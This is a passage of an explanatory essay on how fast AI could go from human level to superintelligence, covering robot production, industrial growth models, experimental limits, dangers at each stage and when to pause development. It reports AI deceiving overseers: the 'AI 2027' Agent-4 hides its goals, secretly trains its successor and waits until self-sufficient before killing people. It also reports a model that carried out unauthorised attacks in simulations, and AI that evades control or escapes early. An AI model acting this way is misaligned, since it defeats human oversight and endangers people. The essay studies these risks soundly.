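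Short-lived robots would delay the build-up less than one might expect. If production doubled every year, robots that each lasted a year would reach any given number in use one year later than robots that lasted forever, and robots that lasted only a week would reach it about six years later. Durability matters more for whether anyone would buy the robots.

Parts are a more immediate limit. Robot joints need reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of the scarcest reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, fewer than the number needed in 2030 according to the table. They expect suppliers to make at least four times as many reducers by then. Based on their estimates of factory space, making 100 million robots a year would take about 200 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

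They also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. One of their historical comparisons is American fighter plane production in the Second World War, where yearly growth in output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Doubling output every year is therefore well within what industry has managed when demand was strong. The main doubt is whether robots will soon be useful enough to create that demand.

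### Robots that build robots

Those estimates assume that people run the factories. In an "industrial explosion", robots build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants needed to make them, so growth no longer depends on the number of human workers.

For this to start, each robot has to lead to more than one new robot before it wears out. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express this as a ratio:

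production–feedback number = robots that each robot adds per year ÷ share of robots that wear out per year

They also multiply the ratio by a factor for how much each robot's productivity rises as the number of robots grows. Without that factor, suppose a fifth of all robots wear out each year. If each robot adds 0.1 robots a year, the ratio is 0.5, and the population shrinks unless people keep making more. If each adds 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and the population grows by itself. Doubling a robot's lifespan doubles the ratio, so Lee's concern about durability matters here too.

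Zaccone and colleagues separate this process from ordinary manufacturing. Their manufacturing scenario grows from 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 to a billion in 2050. They took both end points from other people's estimates, so the scenario is not evidence for either. The world already had close to 1.7 billion motor vehicles in 2023, so a billion complicated machines would not be unprecedented.

To estimate how fast the whole process could go, Binder starts from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour, then uses John von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest the economy could grow if it used its output to build more of itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, which gives the method in detail, puts this rate at 0.788 a year when factories run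 at emergency levels. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by this rate gives a doubling time of about ten and a half months.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Full automation with 2017 methods | About 1 year |
| Construction delays included | Well under 2 years |
| Only half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
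| Better production methods | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar range from the return on buying robots. It estimates that the best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run. If such a robot did the $260,000 worth of work a year used in Binder's method, it would earn back its price in about five months. The wider economy would take longer to double because it would also have to duplicate its steel mills and power stations.

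These rates are for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry and machines, and Binder expects today's economy to take several years to become one. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Mining hardly slows growth because it is only about 1 percent of output, but cheap oil runs out once the economy has grown severalfold.

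Some readers of Part 1 thought chips would be the bottleneck, because advanced chip plants are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that the industry could compensate for long delays by starting more plants. That reply depends partly on how much computing each AI worker uses. Part 1 assumes a central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, but plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower for a while if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing than that.

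He also thinks a few tasks that only people can do would not stop the expansion. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works if those workers can reach and learn the remaining tasks. Lee's mine in Chile suggests that many could not, at least not quickly.

The calculation is good evidence that an automated economy could grow extremely fast, but it assumes that machines can do all the physical work, which Cotra and Lee dispute. If machines can, robots would help with the 10 to 20 years of expansion that Lee expects, so the industrial explosion would shorten that last part of his timeline, but not the wait for a good enough robot.

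### Learning on the job

Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years at most, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sees it as one of the main limits on AI itself. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his April 2025 discussion with Cotra, covers his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In their account, AI that books travel or drives a car has to meet unusual situations in real use and learn from its failures. Developers must wait for those failures, and customers may not want to suffer them.

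The harm that errors cause matters as much as the amount of data. A poor report from a research assistant wastes a reader's time, while a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing wastes money. Narayanan therefore expects AI to spread first where mistakes do little harm, and to transform the economy over decades.

Cotra replied that this describes how long it takes to automate the last job, whereas she worries about where the first drastic effects will appear. AI companies could put most of their effort into AI that improves AI, and turn to the wider economy only once they had a system that learned new jobs quickly. Criminals and others who misuse AI would not wait for cautious institutions to adopt it. Narayanan agreed that this was a central disagreement, but he thought much of the necessary learning would have to happen in real use, so companies could not leave it until last.

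He also said he would change his mind if developers trained an AI mostly in games and simulations and then showed that it could handle messy real tasks, such as planning a wedding. He would find it very strong evidence if AI companies began letting AI make decisions across their own business, including large purchases.

The evidence since then is mixed. Naam's finding that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on tests supports Narayanan, and so do complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra misunderstands what its user wants. Progress in forecasting is some evidence against him, because bots built on general language models nearly caught up with professionals in about a year. But a bad forecast in a tournament does almost no harm, so he would expect AI to improve early at this kind of work. Waymo fits both views, because its software needed years of practice on real roads, but once it worked,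 rides grew tenfold in under two years.

### Whether slow hardware slows thinking

The physical world can limit how fast AI reaches parity, as well as what it can do afterward. Training needs chips and electricity, and if a new chip plant takes over three years to build, the supply of advanced chips in 2028 depends largely on plants that companies have already started. Cotra says TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. Better software can make up for limited hardware for a time, so forecasts of a short takeoff depend heavily on the software feedback loop.

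Tom Reed believes real-world experience is a further limit, which more chips would not remove. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research will not quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields, for these reasons:

1. AI gets good at what it can practise.
2. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record somebody doing it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work.
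3. Learning more from each example does not help where there are no examples.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing examples, because they leave out what customers, rivals and voters will actually do.
5. AI companies therefore have to put their models to work throughout the economy to get the experience.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. In Reed's example from programming, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted on a well-known test. He expects the same to happen to an AI that improves itself inside a data centre, where its scores could rise without any gain in real ability. He compares this to preparing for *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game in which his careful plans fail within minutes.

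People also start jobs without a record of how to do them, and they learn within months. An AI that learned as efficiently would still need real experience, but thousands of copies could gather it at once and share it. Reed answers that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test the methods on. How much this matters depends on how well skills transfer from the problems AI companies do have, such as code, mathematics and games. If they transfer well, Reed's limit might delay superintelligence outside software by only months.

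His point about simulation is stronger in business and politics than in engineering, because competitors change their plans in response to a new company, whereas the laws of physics stay fixed. Real use may also come sooner than his picture of an isolated data centre implies, because AI companies already have many paying customers. However, those customers would have to agree to share their data.

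### How far experiments cap the speed-up

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that experiments limit what intelligence can add. Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, models a researcher who has to pick the next idea to test. With probability *b*, the researcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise the choice is random, and a share *p* of the ideas are productive. The chance that a test is productive is therefore:

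*b* + (1 − *b*) × *p*

Intelligence raises *b* but does not shorten the test. In his main comparison, an ordinary researcher has *b* = 0.1 and a superintelligent one has *b* = 0.9. The table gives the formula's results for both.

| Share of ideas that are productive | Ordinary researcher's chance | Superintelligent researcher's chance | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | None |
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
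| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 times |

The speed-up cannot exceed ninefold (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Luuk also ran simulations in which each discovery could make others possible. When the remaining tasks were easy, superintelligence finished them only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary researcher, because the ordinary researcher wasted little time. When three quarters of the ideas were useless, it was 7.5 times as fast. The largest speed-up was 8.9-fold, in a simulation of physical research, where each test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital case.

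Luuk concludes that a fast takeoff through physical inventions faces a dilemma, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when good ideas are hard to find, and in physical research each of those ideas also takes a long time to test.

The dilemma is real, but the numbers depend on his assumptions. He chose 0.1 for the ordinary researcher, and assuming a less able one would raise the ceiling on the speed-up. In his comparison with *b* = 0.009, superintelligence was up to 55 times as fast. The small speed-up for easy tasks is not very reassuring either, because ordinary researchers would soon finish those tasks anyway.

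His model also omits several ways a better researcher could save time. In the model, a test takes equally long whoever designs it, but a real scientist can look for a shorter test, combine several questions in one experiment or learn more from the same data. The model also has no discoveries made by reasoning alone. Luuk replies that such discoveries still have to wait for confirmation, as when physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Much of that delay was spent building a powerful enough machine, and faster construction could shorten it.

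Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold did this for protein shapes, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, which illustrates Reed's point that AI needs real-world records to practise on. In fields with little such data, experiments would have to come first. Automated laboratories could run many of them at once, but this would not shorten a drug trial.

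Mathematics needs no physical experiments, and most software tests take seconds or hours. Luuk accepts that progress in digital fields can be very fast, though he notes that a theorem has no physical effect until somebody uses it to build something. AI research is mostly digital too, and the experiments that might slow it down need chips rather than patients or mines. A company's AI could become far better than any person at mathematics and software while its first robot factory is still being built.

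## Which dangers come at which stage

The main dangers become possible at different times. AI can attack a computer network without robots, for example, but it would need them to outlive humanity. An early danger can continue after later ones appear.

| Danger | What AI must be able to do | Earliest stage | Basis for placing it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Find and exploit flaws in well-defended networks | Before parity across all cognitive work | Tests on simulated networks |
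| Help with biological weapons | Guide people through difficult laboratory work | Near parity in biology | Conflicting evidence |
| Seizure of power by people who control AI | Replace staff who might disobey | Near parity in office and security work | Argument |
| Loss of control to AI that still needs people | Evade its overseers and direct human workers | After parity across cognitive work | Argument, with a few early signs |
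| AI that can survive without people | Run mines, factories and power plants | Self-sufficiency | Argument from AI's physical needs |

### Dangers near human level

Cyberattacks are the earliest danger because they take place entirely on computers. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The model has since broken into the simulated Zero Energy network, at a time when AI still lagged behind people in much ordinary work. No security team was defending the network, so the test doesn't show how much damage such a model could do to a company that was defending itself.

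The hacking skills of leading models also later appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in 2025 and that the gap has since narrowed. It did not predict whether they would match Claude Mythos Preview's more recent jump.

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial of whether such knowledge helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 of them to work for eight weeks with either language models or only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent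 completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

If the groups were about equal in size, that means four successes against five. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having doubled the completion rate or halved it. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and people without laboratory skills. A trained biologist might gain more from good advice. The trial is still a reason not to infer practical danger from test scores, since a model that outscored nearly all the experts did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

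People who control AI could use it to seize power before AI is able to do so by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a takeover is easier for AI when it is helping people who already have a lot of power. Today even a dictator needs officials, soldiers and police, who can desert or refuse orders. AI that did their work and obeyed only the leader would remove that check.

Replacing officials takes only cognitive work, but replacing soldiers also takes machines, which could arrive well before a self-sufficient economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Their calculation uses only half the volume implied by the drone's dimensions, but at the correct volume the drones would still roughly fill one hangar.

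A small group might also take power without a coup, while elections continue but matter little. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought points out that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. She doubts that they would automatically constrain leaders with vast numbers of fast AI workers.

This is only an argument so far, and it has gaps. A leader would have to trust the AI's loyalty, which developers cannot yet guarantee, and rivals with similar AI could resist. But seizing power this way would not require superintelligence, so this danger would come early, if it comes at all.

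### Control without robots

Once AI matches people across cognitive work, it might escape human control long before robots could replace human workers. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and an AI could likewise pay, persuade or threaten workers.

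There is little direct evidence that an AI model would try to control a society, or that it would succeed. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That is evidence that a capable model can overstep its instructions, but it falls far short of showing either of those things.

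The number of people AI depends on affects what a takeover would look like. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions. While that remains true, it would probably have to gain influence over the companies and governments that already direct those people. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed how the number might shrink. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra said, a few coerced people or willing defectors could become very important.

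Killing everyone would require much more than taking control. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known scenario, a superintelligence secretly builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, then uses them to kill all humans at once. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that ordinary robots could serve the same purpose, but that AI would need some physical infrastructure that worked without people, because otherwise its chips would soon lose power.

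People disagree about how much infrastructure would be enough. Some think a few robots could scavenge chips and solar panels and gradually build more robots. Others reply that those robots would need spare parts from long supply chains and would break down within weeks or months. Lee's examples of scattered physical work support the second view, at least for robots like today's.

This constraint applies only to AI that wants to survive and correctly judges what it needs. An AI that overestimated what its robots could do might destroy itself along with humanity, and people who use AI to start a pandemic may not care whether data centres keep running. AI must be self-sufficient to outlast humanity, but a catastrophe could come much earlier, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

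### The argument for a narrow window

Many people who expect a short takeoff conclude that there will be very little time to deal with these dangers. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will go from about human level to superintelligence within a few years at most.
2. People will face several decisions with enormous consequences during that time.
3. Governments, companies and voters will not be able to decide much faster than they do now.
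4. Some of what they decide, or fail to decide, will be very hard to reverse.

It follows that much of the preparation has to happen before takeoff or early in it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a version that does not require takeoff to happen within months. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress within a decade, which could overwhelm institutions even if superintelligence took most of that decade to arrive. They imagine the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

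Faster technological progress would be a problem because people would not speed up nearly as much. If their thinking also sped up tenfold, history would turn out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through all the inventions of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Some institutions are also slow because of their own rules. In 2020, American regulators met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. But the pandemic is also evidence against the third premise. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* notes that lockdowns went from unthinkable to normal within a few months. Governments can evidently move quickly when they can see the danger and have a simple response, but they might find a takeoff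 inside a company's data centre much harder to see.

AI could help people respond faster, and AI companies are counting on AI labour for safety research during the most dangerous period. Wiblin, introducing an October 2025 interview with Cotra, notes that no company had committed a particular share of its AI labour to this research, and that competition might make it hard to spare any. Governments also face a practical obstacle. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models.

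The fourth premise is strongest for seizures of power. Regimes often fall because their supporters change their minds, but a government that relied on AI could save a perfectly loyal model and replace its workforce with fresh copies forever. The premise is weaker for ordinary regulation, which legislators can amend. So the argument is a good reason to prepare early for attempts to seize power, but a much weaker reason to settle every detail of AI law in advance.

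### Opportunities that close early

A common reply is that most preparation can wait, because a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with what people intended) would take over and make other preparations useless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* agrees that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it much faster, and problems from very advanced nanotechnology will probably arrive late enough for better AI to help with them.

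But other problems arise before AI can solve them. Persuasive AI could damage public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help govern its use. A group that has already used AI to seize a country can also decide what later superintelligence does, so nobody else can use that superintelligence to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities to address a problem close before the problem appears. Governments are now settling norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many drones their armies build years later. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last major agreement has lasted almost 60 years, nearly unchanged. If AI and robots later make asteroid mining profitable, rules written when hardly anyone was interested could determine who owns the asteroids.

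Other preparations take a long time. Countries can need years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligent advisers might not make them trust each other much sooner. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge during a short takeoff will mostly be those who held office when it began, and they will rely largely on what they learned beforehand.

Rivals can find it easier to reach an agreement before they know who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of reaching superintelligence first. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, so both could gain by promising in advance to share. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to promise anything. The argument weakens as soon as one side is confident of winning, and it depends on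 a promise that the winner could not break. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard, though AI might help to enforce them.

AI researchers are losing influence in a similar way. While companies need them, they can put pressure on a reckless company by refusing to work for it. Once AI does their jobs, refusing will no longer have that effect. Unlike the treaty example, this does not depend on superintelligence. AI already does a growing share of AI research, which suggests that researchers' opportunity to use this influence is already shrinking.

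### Danger through gradual adoption

In the narrow-window argument, takeoff is the dangerous period. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could instead lose influence through many small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and government, people's votes and consumer choices may count for less. Governments also treat citizens well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI would reduce that need.

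On this view the danger has no clear starting date. It could begin well before AI matches humans at all cognitive work and continue for decades as AI spreads. If Narayanan is right that AI will spread slowly, people would have more time to notice and respond, but each step might still be hard to refuse. A company that keeps human managers after its rivals have switched to better AI ones may lose business, and no single replacement takes control away from humanity.

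This claim also rests mostly on argument. People have adopted many labour-saving machines without losing control of their governments, although those machines did not make decisions. Gradual disempowerment could also happen quickly. In *AI 2027*, officials hand decisions to AI within months because AI makes better decisions than people do.

Whether AI changes society before or after takeoff affects how well prepared people will be. Forethought contrasts two scenarios. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough leads quickly to superintelligence, and leaders face it with much the same institutions as today. In a "turbocharged economy", AI spreads through many industries first, so people learn by trial and error how to handle AI workers near human level. By takeoff, they may be richer and more willing to spend on safety, or they may be dealing with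 mass unemployment and governments that cannot keep up.

Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous but thinks people give it too much attention, because technology rarely advances in one large jump. Recent evidence is mixed. About a billion people were already using chatbots every week when Forethought wrote, so AI is spreading before superintelligence arrives. But METR's report on Anthropic describes one company speeding up its research with models the public cannot use, which is closer to the silent path. People can also influence the order in which AI systems arrive. For example, they could put more effort into AI tools that help them reason and reach agreements, so that those tools come before the most dangerous systems.

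### Danger that lasts as long as superintelligence

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that the danger would last as long as superintelligence existed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from an interview and compares it with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects the risks to be manageable.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because developers would have to write the most complicated software ever made, without a single bug, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more while it changed itself and enemies attacked it. People can recover from an ordinary cyberattack, but not from an existential catastrophe. If he is right, most of the problem remains after a safe takeoff, and whether AI spends one year or ten near human level hardly matters compared with the centuries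 afterwards.

LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually and correct its faults as they go. He compares the process to a contest between attackers and defenders. In his view, if a hostile AI tries to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant will block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks new ideas spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive advantage.

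According to Koçak and colleagues, Yampolskiy and LeCun agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. Yampolskiy's demand for perfect software is too strict if most failures are small and recoverable, since people live safely with plenty of faulty software. LeCun's optimism depends on defenders having AI about as good as the attackers'. The narrow gap between open and leading models gives him some support, but a lead of even a few months could be very large during a fast takeoff, and the rapid spread of AI capabilities that keeps the gap narrow also gives criminals better tools.

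The total risk also depends on whether the yearly risk falls over time. A constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 percent over a century, whereas the total could stay low if superintelligence kept making itself and the world safer. Yampolskiy has to show that the yearly risk cannot fall towards zero, and bugs in today's software are not enough to show that.

### A reason to wait

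The years before AI can sustain itself without human labour might be relatively safe, because an AI that needs human workers has a strong reason not to kill them. But a misaligned AI would have the same reason to behave well until it could do without them, so people might wrongly take its good behaviour as evidence of good intentions.

In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 stays inside the company that built it. Eli Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that a copy that escaped would risk getting caught and would find few chips to run on, because the leading companies control most of them. The AI inside those companies would also soon overtake it. By staying, Agent-4 can secretly train its successor to serve Agent-4's goals, and the company and the government then let that successor make more and more of their decisions.

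In the scenario Lifland discusses, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. He thinks people lose the ability to regain control at about the same time. Yet life goes on fairly well for most people for the next two years. The United States and China let robots build factories and more robots in special zones, at first with human help. The AI kills almost everyone only in 2030, when it no longer needs that help.

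Lifland argues that the AI delays because it has little to lose by waiting. It considers people very unlikely to take back control, and the distant galaxies that slip out of reach each year are a tiny fraction of what it could eventually have. A solar flare or another rare disaster might disrupt its plans, but waiting lets it make almost certain that it can survive without people. Lifland admits that the forecasters did not think much about the exact timing, and that it is slightly odd for the AI to be so sure of its control and so unsure of its factories. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 percent, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources.

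Waiting makes sense for an AI only if it expects its goals to survive. Developers may replace a model within months, and if it cannot pass its goals to its successor, waiting could mean losing its chance to achieve them. Lifland thinks this may be the strongest reason for an AI to escape early. Faster progress would give such a model less time and could lead it to act while it was still weak enough to fail, and a failed attempt would at least warn people.

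*AI 2027* avoids this outcome by assuming that Agent-4 can align its successor even though human developers could not align Agent-4. This is possible, since Lifland guesses that Agent-4 would put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as they did, but it is a large assumption.

People would also find it hard to tell whether a peaceful period was safe or a misaligned AI was waiting to act. Cotra suggests watching whether a misaligned AI takes steps towards self-sufficiency, but companies would take many of the same steps for profit, such as building robot factories and automating chip plants. People would expect to see a peaceful, fast-growing economy in either case, so they would have to look for evidence in the AI's goals and in how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

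### Does a short passage mean a short danger?

If AI stays near human level for only a year, some dangers from human-level AI would also last only a year, because stronger AI would quickly prevent them. For example, an aligned superintelligence might repair the flaws that human-level hackers exploit, and computer owners might install the repairs promptly.

The conclusion does not follow for most of the other dangers. People can go on running copies of a human-level model long after its developer has built something better, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. A group that seized a country during takeoff could still be ruling it decades later. If AI speeds up science, it may also help people invent weapons that remain dangerous whatever happens to AI afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years.

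People would have more time to act if AI stayed near human level for longer. In *AI 2027*, the deaths come in 2030, but the last chance to prevent them is around the end of 2027. Someone who planned around the date of the deaths would think there were two more years to prepare than there really were.

How long AI stays near human level also determines how often people need to check for warning signs. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too infrequent if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. If takeoff lasted eleven months, one assessment could take place just before it began and the next just after it ended.

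## Calculations of when to slow down

Pausing AI development too early delays new medicines and other benefits while AI is still fairly safe, but a disaster may happen first if the pause comes too late. Several researchers have tried to calculate the best time to slow AI development.

### State risk and step risk

The calculations use a distinction between state risk and step risk from Bostrom's 2014 book. State risk builds up for as long as AI stays at a given capability, because every extra month gives a model more chances to escape control. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher capability, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Step risk depends on how far developers advance capability, regardless of how long they take.

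A researcher can turn a forecast of capability into a forecast of risk by assigning a monthly state risk to each level of capability and a step risk to each advance, then adding up these risks over the forecast period. If the total (the cumulative hazard) is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. For example, a risk of 1 percent a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a chance of about 11 percent.

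Suppose takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which means *H* = 1.39, split equally between state risk and step risk. If takeoff lasts twice as long and nobody learns anything about safety in the extra time, the state risk doubles, the step risk stays the same, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5 percent. For the slowdown to help, safety research in the extra time would have to cut both risks by more than a third.

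### Three months with most of the danger

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applied this method to the takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI. Capability rises slowly at first and then quickly, because better AI speeds up AI research. AI takes about 15 months to get halfway and about 3 months to cover the rest, and those last 3 months account for three quarters of the cumulative hazard.

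The chance of catastrophe is then 29 percent over the first 15 months and, if the world gets through those, 65 percent over the last three. On average, each of the last three months is as dangerous as the first 15 together. The table applies Gan's formulas to particular months.

| Months since the Automated Coder | Share of the distance covered | Chance of catastrophe so far | State risk per month if AI stays there |
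|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 10% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 29% | 15% | 2% |
| 15 | 49% | 29% | 5% |
| 16 | 60% | 38% | 8% |
| 17 | 75% | 52% | 17% |
| 18 | 100% | 75% | 45% |

The last column gives the risk before any further safety research lowers it. On these numbers, a company could stop at the Automated Coder for a year at little risk. If it raced ahead and stopped only at month 18, its AI would have nearly a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within a month.

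These results depend on illustrative inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that half the danger is state risk and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the distance. If all the danger were step risk, stopping would be safe at any level. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and also tries 25 percent, which gives a risk of about 7 percent in the first 15 months and 19 percent in the last three.

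These choices have less effect on how much of the danger falls near the end. Even if every part of the distance were equally dangerous, half the danger would fall in the last three months, because AI covers half the distance in that time. But this holds only if progress accelerates sharply, and the models of automated AI research leave open whether it will.

Gan also tries a 36-month takeoff, which is well within the range of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. This version keeps the overall figure at 75 percent, so it cannot show whether a slower takeoff is safer. By the same formulas, AI reaches the halfway point at about month 32, so doubling the length of takeoff lengthens its most dangerous part only from three months to four.

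The longer takeoff also changes the best time to pause. Suppose the leading country pauses alone while a rival six months behind keeps going. In the 18-month version, the leader's best option is to pause at the start, which leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe worldwide. In the 36-month version, its best option is to wait until about month 15, which still leaves a 49 percent chance.

### How much safety a month of research buys

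The value of a pause depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts the danger of every later AI model by almost two thirds. Gan derived that figure by assuming that a one-year pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement of what strict regulation would achieve. Because the calculation assumes that pausing works, its results are not evidence for pausing.

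Gan (2026) considers what happens if safety research is less productive than that in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The AI Futures Project has suggested that governments cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example at 1 percent a month. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be 57 times a similar cap without safety research, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. With all of a company's computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months.

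The government also wants to stay ahead of its rivals, so it allows development to run at most a year late, for a total of 30 months. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. If the research is less productive than that, the government must accept more danger or more delay. It has to write the rules before it knows how productive the research will be.

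A company can meet both limits by doing the safety research first. Its computing quadruples every year in this scenario, so after spending the first year on safety, it needs only an eighth of its computing, instead of half, to do the research it would have done at full speed. It can put much of the rest into further safety work. Gan finds that such a plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI over five years. This is a good argument for an early pause if what researchers learn from the first models still applies to much stronger ones.

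### Binder's rule

Waiting is also risky, because a war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a simple rule for this trade-off that Binder proposed in 2021. Under this rule, developers should keep waiting while a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the yearly background risk, and launch when the two are equal.

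Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent, far more than any plausible background risk. Once the launch risk falls to 1 percent, another year raises the chance of success only from 99 to 99.1 percent. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, then it is time to launch.

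| Background risk per year | Launch when the risk of catastrophe is | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1% | About 38 years |
| 1% | About 9% | About 17 years |
| 2.5% | About 19% | About 9 years |

The right time to launch therefore depends heavily on which dangers count as background. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly concludes that delay reduces total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others. But a government that fears defeat in a war faces more background risk than humanity as a whole, so it would launch sooner, and everyone else would share the danger from its AI.

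Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines this conflict between individual and common interests. Standard investment theory predicts that people will delay a decision when the outcome is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this by modelling it as a race in which each country tries to act before the other.

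Binder's rule can also give the wrong answer if safety research is slow now but will speed up later. A developer that compared only this year's progress with this year's risk might launch just before the most useful period of research.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

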